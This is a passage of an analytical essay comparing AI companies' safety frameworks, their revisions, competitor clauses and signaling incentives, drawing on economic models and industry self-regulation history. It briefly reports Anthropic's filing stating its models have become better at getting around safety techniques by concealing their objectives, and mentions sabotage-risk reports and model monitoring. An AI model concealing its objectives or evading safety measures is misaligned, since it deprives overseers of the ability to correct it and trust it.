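The remedy in the model is a central government that will later impose one policy on every district. Each district then wants its own policy to win, which can lead it to experiment more and choose a policy that others could accept. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament. The disadvantage is that a district may have to adopt a policy that suits it badly. Andrews cites Massachusetts, whose health reform became a model for the federal Affordable Care Act.

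If AI companies expect regulation, they may be in a tournament of this kind, and writing a framework that others could adopt would be a sensible way to enter it. However, the districts in the model can see which experiments succeeded. Success is harder to judge in AI, because a company that has never had a catastrophe may have had good safeguards, harmless models or luck. A company would also benefit if everyone adopted its rules, whether or not they were the best.

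### What Anthropic changed and why

The best evidence of deliberate learning is the changelog in Anthropic's RSP. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, with an earlier round if a model's effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of the algorithms) had grown fourfold. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had made teams concentrate on testing often rather than on making the tests more comprehensive and improving their methods.

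Its review of the first year supports this. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model tested like that may look safer than it is. So the three-month rule, which was meant to catch danger early, was plausibly producing worse evidence. A legislator about to fix a testing interval in law would want to know this.

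Anthropic also replaced fixed tests with an "affirmative case", an argument, based on all the evidence, that a model is far enough from a threshold. It said that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Staff had already run into the approval problem when they replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy with ones they considered better, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first.

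But under the new approach, a company writes its own argument, which is much less likely to contradict the company than a fixed test is. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that showing a model hadn't crossed its AI research threshold had come to require assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had promised additional reports on the risk of sabotage by its models so that it wouldn't have to rely on those assessments alone. A company that replaces outdated fixed tests with its own arguments therefore needs someone else to judge those arguments.

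The AI research threshold has changed repeatedly. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two thresholds, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.0, in February 2026, referred to AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress, and in July it excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

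Critics found a flaw, and the company fixed it quickly and published its reasoning. This is about as clear a sign of learning as a company document can provide. Still, both changes chose the reading that is harder for a model to meet, which would also suit a company whose models were getting close to the threshold.

Not every revision went in that direction. Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power in April 2026. The change that fits this reading least well came on May 14, 2025, when Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a way around the safeguards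 than from theft. The argument is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections. It isn't clear from a changelog whether Anthropic made the change because of this argument or came up with the argument to justify a looser rule it needed.

### OpenAI's reasons for its 2025 revision

OpenAI gave four reasons for rewriting its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had relied on its models being too weak to cause severe harm, and it expected that to end soon. It was releasing models more often. More companies were building frontier models, so it wanted to share its latest thinking. Both OpenAI and the wider field had also learned from a year of using frameworks.

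The first reason fits what OpenAI changed. If a model is no longer too weak to be dangerous, someone has to check its safeguards, and OpenAI introduced Safeguards Reports for this purpose in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). As releases became more frequent, it turned to automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper investigations by experts to check those tests.

Anthropic faced much the same conflict between frequent tests and good tests and chose to test less often, while OpenAI turned to automated testing. Regulators therefore have two real alternatives to compare. However, The Decoder noted that OpenAI's update came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That may be true, but a company would also choose automated testing if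 it had already set its release schedule and needed tests that fit it.

OpenAI also set five criteria for the dangers it would track most closely. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new" (existing tools couldn't already cause it), and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Under these criteria, OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category and removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

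The announcement doesn't specify which criterion persuasion failed to meet. It was most likely the last one, since propaganda usually does its damage gradually. Karnofsky had argued seven months earlier that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents, so a respectable case for the change existed outside OpenAI. Google, however, has a critical level for harmful manipulation. The two companies have given opposite answers to the specific question of whether a capability threshold can do much about a gradual harm. Of all the differences between frameworks, this one may look most like a considered policy alternative.

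### A reason is not yet an experiment

A company can have good reasons for a rule without testing whether the rule works. Testing it by experiment means deciding beforehand what would count as success, then comparing the result with what happens under a different rule. Anthropic doesn't report comparing how many dangerous abilities it would catch on its three-month and six-month schedules. It does describe its outside reviews of risk reports as "an experiment", because no established procedure exists. Reviewers receive the report with few redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But the RSP doesn't specify what result would lead Anthropic to extend or abandon the reviews.

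Defenders of this reading can concede that the differences between frameworks are not a controlled comparison and keep much of their argument, because regulators can use the frameworks as prototypes to learn which rules are workable and where they fail. Anthropic, for example, found within about a year that tests written into its policy went out of date, which is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute. It did not find out whether affirmative cases prevent more harm.

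### Inheritance and accident

Some differences may have very little to do with anyone's judgment about risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment essay, anyone who has a model's weights can effectively remove its safeguards, so a company that releases weights can't rely on screening users' requests. Under a strict threshold, it might have to stop releasing them. Meta was releasing the weights of its Llama models when it wrote its 2025 framework, in which the critical level depends on whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack. Meta may sincerely believe that only added risk matters, but its business also needed a threshold that open models could stay below. Karnofsky seems to have had this kind of pressure in mind when he made up his own example of a commitment, so that it would be free of the "commercial, legal, or other objectives" that can affect a corporate policy.

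Legal requirements also explain some differences. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and took the definition of catastrophic risk from California's law, so the document covers much smaller disasters than the company's Preparedness Framework does. Anyone who compared it with another company's voluntary framework could mistake a legal definition for a disagreement about safety.

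Some wording is accidental. Strumpf recounts that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. If legislators can copy a rule that carelessly, companies can presumably introduce differences without meaning to. Google's phrase "any team of researchers" could be a careful choice or a slip. Anthropic's ambiguous research threshold was apparently a slip, since the company corrected it once readers noticed. But accident is a poor explanation when a company knows about an ambiguity and leaves it in place for years.

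Inherited differences can still teach regulators something. A law that covers both open and closed models needs rules that work for each, and companies with different businesses will discover different problems. Callander and Harstad found that some difference between districts helps because it makes them less tempted to wait for a neighbor's results. But this defense no longer supports the claim that the differences are deliberate. The variety would be useful because companies' circumstances differ, whether or not anyone had weighed the alternatives, and each lesson might apply only to similar companies.

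### What this reading predicts

If companies design their frameworks as deliberate policy alternatives, they should revise them in response to test results, incidents or criticism, and should tighten terms as well as loosen them. The reasons they give for their choices should be specific enough that evidence could prove them wrong. For example, OpenAI should revise its approach if its expert investigations keep finding abilities that its automated tests missed, and Anthropic should test more often if a dangerous ability goes unnoticed for months.

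If the differences are deliberate policy alternatives, companies should also copy one another's successful terms, including burdensome ones. OpenAI's use of report formats like Anthropic's is weak evidence, because a report format is easy to adopt. A rival's decision to give an outside body a veto over releases would be much stronger evidence. Frameworks should also become more alike on questions that evidence has settled and stay different on open ones, such as persuasion.

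If the frameworks differ because companies made deliberate policy choices, a company that drops a term that hasn't worked should replace it with something that serves the same purpose. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 is a hard case for this reading, because the company's explanation depended partly on what its rivals might do. A company should also keep to its threshold when one of its own models reaches it, since a considered judgment about tolerable danger shouldn't change because a valuable product is ready.

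## The case that the differences are signals to customers, staff, investors and regulators

A company that believes in its threshold and one that only wants to look careful can publish the same sentence, and both can give sensible reasons for it. Economists have studied how to tell such cases apart since the 1970s, mostly in job markets. They ask what someone who didn't mean the promise would lose by making it.

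### When a promise is informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can't tell strong applicants from weak ones before hiring them. In its example, a weak applicant is worth 1 to the employer and a strong one is worth 2. Education costs weak applicants 1 per unit and strong applicants half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the required amount is between 1 and 2 units, strong applicants will get the education and weak ones won't, because it would cost weak applicants more than the extra pay and strong applicants less. The employer's belief that educated applicants are stronger then turns out to be correct, even though the education doesn't make anyone better at the job.

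Education works as a signal because it is harder for weak applicants. If it were equally hard for everyone, weak and strong applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. The exact standard is also partly arbitrary, since requiring 1.1 units of education would sort applicants as well as requiring 1.9. If safety frameworks work in a similar way, a company may set a threshold where its audience expects a serious company to set it, which may not be where the danger begins.

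Some invented numbers show how this might apply to a pause commitment. Suppose being believed safe is worth 10 to a company, and there is a 0.5 probability that a model will reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready. If that happens, a safety-minded company would lose 6 from the delay and another company would lose 30. The safety-minded company loses less because its safeguards are further along and it puts some value on the harm it avoids. The expected losses are 3 and 15, so only the safety-minded company gains from making the promise. Readers can trust the promise because the other company wouldn't make it.

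Now suppose either company can rewrite its promise at a reputational loss of 4. If the threshold binds, both will rewrite, even the safety-minded one, because 4 is less than the 6 or 30 they would lose by keeping the promise. Each therefore expects to lose 0.5 × 4 = 2 by committing, which is less than the 10 the promise is worth, so both commit and a reader learns nothing from the text. A promise that everyone makes would soon be worth less than 10, but companies would keep making it as long as it was worth more than 2.

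If rewriting meant a loss of 8 instead, the safety-minded company would wait and the other would rewrite. Both might still make the promise, so readers could tell them apart only by what each did at the threshold. The distance to the threshold also matters. If the probability of reaching it unprepared were 0.1, the second company would expect to lose only 3 even if it could never rewrite, so it would commit as well.

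The same arithmetic suggests why frameworks would differ. If a safety-minded company's customers never asked about catastrophic risk, being believed safe might be worth only 2 to it. It wouldn't make a promise with an expected cost of 3, however much it cared about safety. A weak framework is therefore poor evidence that a company is careless, and may only show that it has a different audience.

Companies can easily rewrite their frameworks, as the nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy show. How much a company loses by doing so therefore depends mostly on who is paying attention and what they can do about it.

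### Customers and recruits

There is little direct evidence about what business customers think of safety frameworks. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic for investors, counts the company's published safety research, legal form and Long-Term Benefit Trust among Anthropic's selling points to regulated industries. But the profile puts coding first, and estimates that Claude handles 42 to 54 percent of businesses' AI coding work, against about 21 percent for OpenAI. This is an investor's opinion of why customers buy, and it suggests that Claude's ability matters to them at least as much as Anthropic's caution.

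Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which may be why its framework resembles an ordinary product safety policy. A bank choosing a model, for example, probably worries more about leaked data and wrong answers than about someone making a pathogen. A promise about biological weapons could still reassure the bank, as a sign that the developer is careful in general.

Taking a stand on safety can also drive customers away. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to give blanket permission for lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.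 The refusal concerned permitted uses rather than a capability threshold, but it cost Anthropic much more than most statements in a framework do.

Recruits are another audience. The State of AI, a website, reports that the engineer Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Coxon resigned that September and publicly called for a pause in development, but described Anthropic's safety work as sincere, though hard to protect when competitors are moving. His case shows that a reputation for safety can attract people a frontier developer wants to hire, but it is weak evidence about why Anthropic wrote its framework.

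*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. The post says that Anthropic's staff broadly share the movement's values, and argues that the company is under strong pressure to appear to follow them to keep talented staff and their loyalty. The post also accuses Anthropic's leaders of deception, so it is not a neutral source on their motives, but the pressure would exist even if they were completely sincere.

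Employees, unlike the other audiences, can see much of what the company does. Making them an empty promise is therefore riskier, because they would notice that it was empty and could resign or tell others. They may also have a formal way to report problems. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an anonymous channel through which staff can report possible violations of the RSP. Of all the audiences, staff are probably the most able to penalize a company for breaking a promise.

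### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before selling shares to the public. On the cover page, the company describes its structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company organized by the seven founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes.

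This structure makes it easier to keep a promise that investors dislike, because outside shareholders couldn't outvote the founders if the founders delayed a profitable model, but it doesn't oblige the founders to delay anything. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the AI companies, says the founders can also overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees' beliefs about the company may therefore affect who controls it, as well as whether they stay.

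About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages concern threats to the business. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

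The State of AI argues that these warnings deserve more weight than Anthropic's earlier ones. For five years, talking about existential risk was "unusually cheap" for the company and helped set it apart from competitors. In a prospectus, managers are legally liable for how they describe risks to prospective investors.

This is partly right, because investors can sue a company that hides a danger it knows about. But leaving out a danger is much more likely to get a company into legal trouble than listing too many, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything. The warnings are therefore better evidence that Anthropic considers these dangers possible than that it considers them likely, and they don't show what it would give up to prevent them.

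Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company going public, while Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. They are probably using different standards, since the warnings are startling compared with an ordinary prospectus but mild compared with the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a 10 to 25 percent chance of AI destroying humanity. One would expect this change of emphasis from a company that adapts its message to its audience, because recruits may want to hear that a company would sacrifice profits for safety, but most investors don't.

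According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan in its prospectus is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't. Under the RSP, a model that greatly speeds up AI research crosses one of the company's most important thresholds. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can want an ability and also fear it. But someone who had read only the prospectus would expect Anthropic to respond to such a model quite differently than someone who had read only the RSP would.

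Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is unsurprising in a document written for investors, but it is a reason not to rely on securities law for the disclosures that safety regulators need.

### Promises that head off a law

Companies may also adopt a framework so that legislators feel less need to regulate them. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modeled how this could work in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). People who want a law have to organize and campaign for it, which takes time and money. If an industry voluntarily does enough of what they want, the campaign is no longer worth the effort.

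Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 3, leaving a net gain of 7. If companies offer voluntary measures worth slightly more than 7, the public does better by accepting them, and the companies avoid the stricter law. Heading off regulation can therefore benefit both sides, provided the companies deliver the measures.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their releases when the threat increased. So a wish to avoid regulation can lead to real improvements. But toxic releases can be measured in pounds. If legislators can see only an AI safety framework's text and not how well the company follows it, the company might be able to avoid a law with the text alone.

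Frameworks did not prevent laws in California or New York, and Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of the California law than the one that passed. A company that wanted its framework to replace legislation would be unlikely to do that. But it might still hope to shape the law. In 2026, a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked, and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinizes AI companies, objected that it would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

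### What happened in the chemical industry

The best-known test of voluntary promises comes from the American chemical industry. The industry's reputation worsened sharply after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 its trade association created Responsible Care, a program of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

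Responsible Care resembled today's safety frameworks in several ways. Its codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff but didn't specify how much they had to reduce pollution. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check their assessments. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

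King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the program's members with other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what would be expected from its size and its part of the industry.

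The program had attracted the dirtier companies. Members also tended to be larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster.

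The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after the program began, mainly among non-members, perhaps because the program drew activists' and neighbors' attention to companies that had stayed out. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, and so looked dirtier than they were relative to non-members.

King and Lenox suggested that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" by making the companies that adopt it look alike. Without one, companies respond to public pressure in slightly different ways, and outsiders can use these differences to tell good companies from bad ones. This gives regulators a reason to value variety among safety frameworks even if the terms are mostly signals, because a company that promises unusually little may be revealing something. But the differences are only informative if somebody checks the companies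 that promise a lot.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. The representative thereby partly conceded the point, since the original program had lacked outside checks. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs discipline members through pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

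King and Lenox pointed to nuclear power as a more hopeful case. The industry's own institute inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Like frontier AI, nuclear power involved only a few companies, but regulation limited economic competition among them, which is not true of AI developers.

An accident at one company can damage the reputation of a whole industry, as Bhopal did for chemicals. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) explains that this gives companies a reason to regulate themselves together, but also lets each one rely on the others' efforts. AI developers have the same incentive to leave the effort to others, and outsiders would find it harder to detect those that do. King and Lenox could do their research only because the law required chemical companies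 to report their emissions. No comparable public record exists of how often dangerous requests get past an AI company's safeguards.

### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

The nearest equivalent for AI is a study of the voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

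In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point only if they found it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

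The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent, and Apple came last with 13. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The results section gives this average as 22.9 percent, but with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, it can't be more than 21.)

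Some of the details look like signaling. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this. OpenAI, the top scorer, didn't get the point for reporting its models' limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

But a zero in this study doesn't mean a company broke a commitment. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights, and they had mostly not promised to publish what they did. Some of the commitments also made little sense for some signatories, such as companies that largely don't develop models. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

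The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The members might take safety more seriously, or they might only be better at writing about it. The study can't separate these explanations because it measured public evidence of good conduct, which a company would also produce if it mainly wanted to look good. It also doesn't show what companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report afterward what they did for each commitment, and especially whether the commitment changed their behavior.

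### The safety appeals of autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he proposed that companies bring in outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for regulation and independent testing.

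Experts and former government evaluators interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The US midterm elections were approaching, and both companies were preparing to list their shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the talk of existential risk distracted from present dangers such as military AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the demands for a slowdown fearmongering.

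An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That is a fair reply to the suspicion about timing, since Anthropic held the position long before the election or the share sale. It is a weaker reply to the charge that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, because that could have been true all along. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. This is a better kind of answer because, unlike publishing an essay, pausing training costs money.

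Anthropic's appeal also became more limited when it addressed investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing the company to admit outside evaluators on its own, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Slowing down would cost much more than admitting evaluators, so the expensive part of the proposal depends on other companies.

### A signal can be sincere

Defenders of the companies can accept most of this and still believe the companies are sincere. Spence observed that a person who gets an education "need not think of himself as signaling". A student may love the subject and also impress employers. Similarly, a company can adopt a threshold because it fears biological weapons and still benefit when recruits admire it for doing so. So a promise isn't evidence of insincerity just because it improves the company's image.

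AI companies may also have more reason than job applicants to protect their reputations. Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, and noted that more prominent participants can acquire one. The leading AI developers are few and well known, and they release new models several times a year. If readers stop believing a company after it breaks one promise, it no longer benefits from making others.

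Amodei made a version of this argument in October 2026, in reply to Calvin, who had listed actions that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's stated mission. These included $500 billion in deals for computing power and the removal of its unilateral pause commitment. Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety over the previous year that were costly to its business, including its support for California's law, strong filters against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He admitted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, but defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

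Mowshowitz agrees that these actions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them. To count as signals by Spence's standard, they must also have been more expensive for a company that didn't care about safety. The biological filters probably meet that standard, because they turn away some legitimate users and only a company that values preventing an attack gets something in return. The refusal to sell to Chinese companies is harder to judge, because a company that wanted the American government's goodwill might have done the same.

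Amodei's list is better evidence about Anthropic than about its framework. Most of the items, such as the Pentagon dispute and the support for legislation, aren't requirements of the RSP. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic cares about safety and still not know whether it would keep a given promise in the RSP once that became expensive.

A reputation also stops binding a company once the company would gain more by breaking its promise than the reputation is worth, and that gain rises with the value of the next model. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, considers five things that might make Anthropic postpone a training run: its own policy, its customers, the partners who finance its computing, its public shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It concludes that the first four have already lost their force or never had any. That may be too pessimistic about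 customers, who can leave quickly, but it is hard to think of a case where customers left an AI company because it had weakened its framework.

### What to expect if the terms are signals

If frameworks are mostly signals, the differences between them should depend more on each company's audiences than on the dangers of its models. Two companies with similar models but different customers would publish different promises. A company would also stress different things to recruits, investors and regulators, as Anthropic seems to have done in its prospectus. New promises would tend to appear before share sales, elections and votes on legislation, rather than mainly after worrying test results.

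Companies would also make their firmest promises about distant dangers, and soften those promises as their models approached the threshold. They would put more effort into safeguards that outsiders can see, such as published reports, than into ones they can't, such as protection against dishonest employees. An audit of the hidden safeguards would be a good test, because a company that mainly wanted to look careful would have neglected them.

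A company's attitude to auditors should also indicate how good its safeguards are. A company with good safeguards gains from letting outsiders confirm this, because its promises then become more believable than those of its rivals. If its safeguards are poor, it should prefer reviewers that it chooses itself and whose findings it can keep private. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want independent checks, but a company with poor safeguards could easily say the same. They would send a stronger signal by giving an auditor the right to publish a damaging report without their consent.

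The strongest evidence against the signaling explanation would be a company that kept an expensive promise when nobody outside would have known about a breach. Such cases are hard to find almost by definition, but employees' testimony or documents released in a lawsuit could reveal them.

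## The case that competition pulls frameworks toward the least demanding terms

A company can mean everything it writes in its framework and still weaken it later, because how much a safeguard hurts its competitive position depends partly on whether rivals have it too. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. No developer would be at a disadvantage if they all had that overhead, but if only OpenAI did, its rivals could use the same computing power to train better models or charge less.

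In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe a fast and a slow way for standards to fall. One company might drop a safeguard and the rest follow at once, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. Or companies might make small concessions that each look harmless, without anyone tracking the total. Twelve successive decisions that each raised the overall risk by 5 percent would leave it about 80 percent higher.

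### How competitor clauses spread

A footnote in Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, already contained a competitor clause. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

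Version 2 of Anthropic's framework, in October 2024, no longer required an emergency before the company could lower its safeguards. It could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It no longer promised to consult the authorities first, but said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

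This wording lasted until February 2026, and many readers seem to have missed it. Karnofsky, who led development of version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always allowed such a change. But he conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". So for over two years, some of Anthropic's audience probably gave it credit for a firmer promise than it had made.

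Five more companies adopted terms of this kind between February and April 2025. By October, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen frameworks compared the company's models with those of competitors, explicitly or by implication. Some comparisons are slight. Amazon, for example, asks whether a model helps an attacker more than "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include rival models. The timing doesn't show that anyone copied Anthropic, because the Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by early 2025.

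OpenAI's clause is the most detailed, and says that if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, "then we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

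Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to the sentence saying OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists fairly demanding conditions right after that sentence. Because OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, legislators would learn when it had lowered its safeguards and which rival it blamed. But the condition that OpenAI remain more protective than the rival is only as strict as the rival's own safeguards. If those safeguards stopped 10 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet that condition by stopping 11 percent.

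OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold and how well those companies protect them. The clause's conditions don't apply to this judgment, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without OpenAI having to announce an exception.

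In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", a line it removed in September. Version 3.1 of its framework still contains the related statement that Google's measures would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". That statement neither permits nor requires anything, but Google's rules for accepting risk have a practical effect. For biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, they let Google count it in a model's favor that similarly capable models have few protections. The rules don't list that consideration for safeguards against misalignment or the dangers of automated AI research.

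### Anthropic's promises to match its rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its footnote with Appendix A, which describes three scenarios in which competitors' conduct would oblige it to do more.

Anthropic's "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies if there is clear evidence that only Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past its AI research threshold. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant. Delaying would shrink the lead, so if Anthropic were six months ahead and considered a lead of under two months insignificant, it would have to wait at most about four months.

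Anthropic's duty to delay until it matches its rivals' safety measures applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, models posing the risk can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. A single careless competitor therefore removes this duty. If there were four competitors and each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting this standard, the chance that all four did would be about 41 percent.

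Anthropic's "general upleveling" commitment applies if even one competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could feasibly copy, but Anthropic then promises only a "significant effort" to match it.

In all three scenarios, Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards, or at least try to. Its old footnote, OpenAI's clause and Google's rules for accepting risk only permit a company to do less. But Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models. If it does, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to encourage regulation.

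Direction alone is not enough to rank the clauses, because their starting points differ. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals lagged. It now promises a lower level, including the ASL-3 protections it already has, and will go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor lacks safeguards before lowering its own, so uncertainty about rivals keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place. Under Anthropic's Appendix A, the same uncertainty leaves Anthropic without a duty to delay. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it would then use its best judgment. A clause that only allows a company to weaken its commitments can therefore be more demanding than one that only requires it to strengthen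 them.

### A game between two companies

A simple game shows when such clauses could make a difference. Two companies each decide whether to keep an expensive safeguard or waive it. The numbers are invented and measure what each outcome is worth to the company in the left-hand column, counting profit, reputation and any value it puts on safety.

| | Rival keeps its safeguard | Rival waives it |
|---|---|---|
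| Company keeps its safeguard | 3 | 0 |
| Company waives it | 4 or 2 | 1 |

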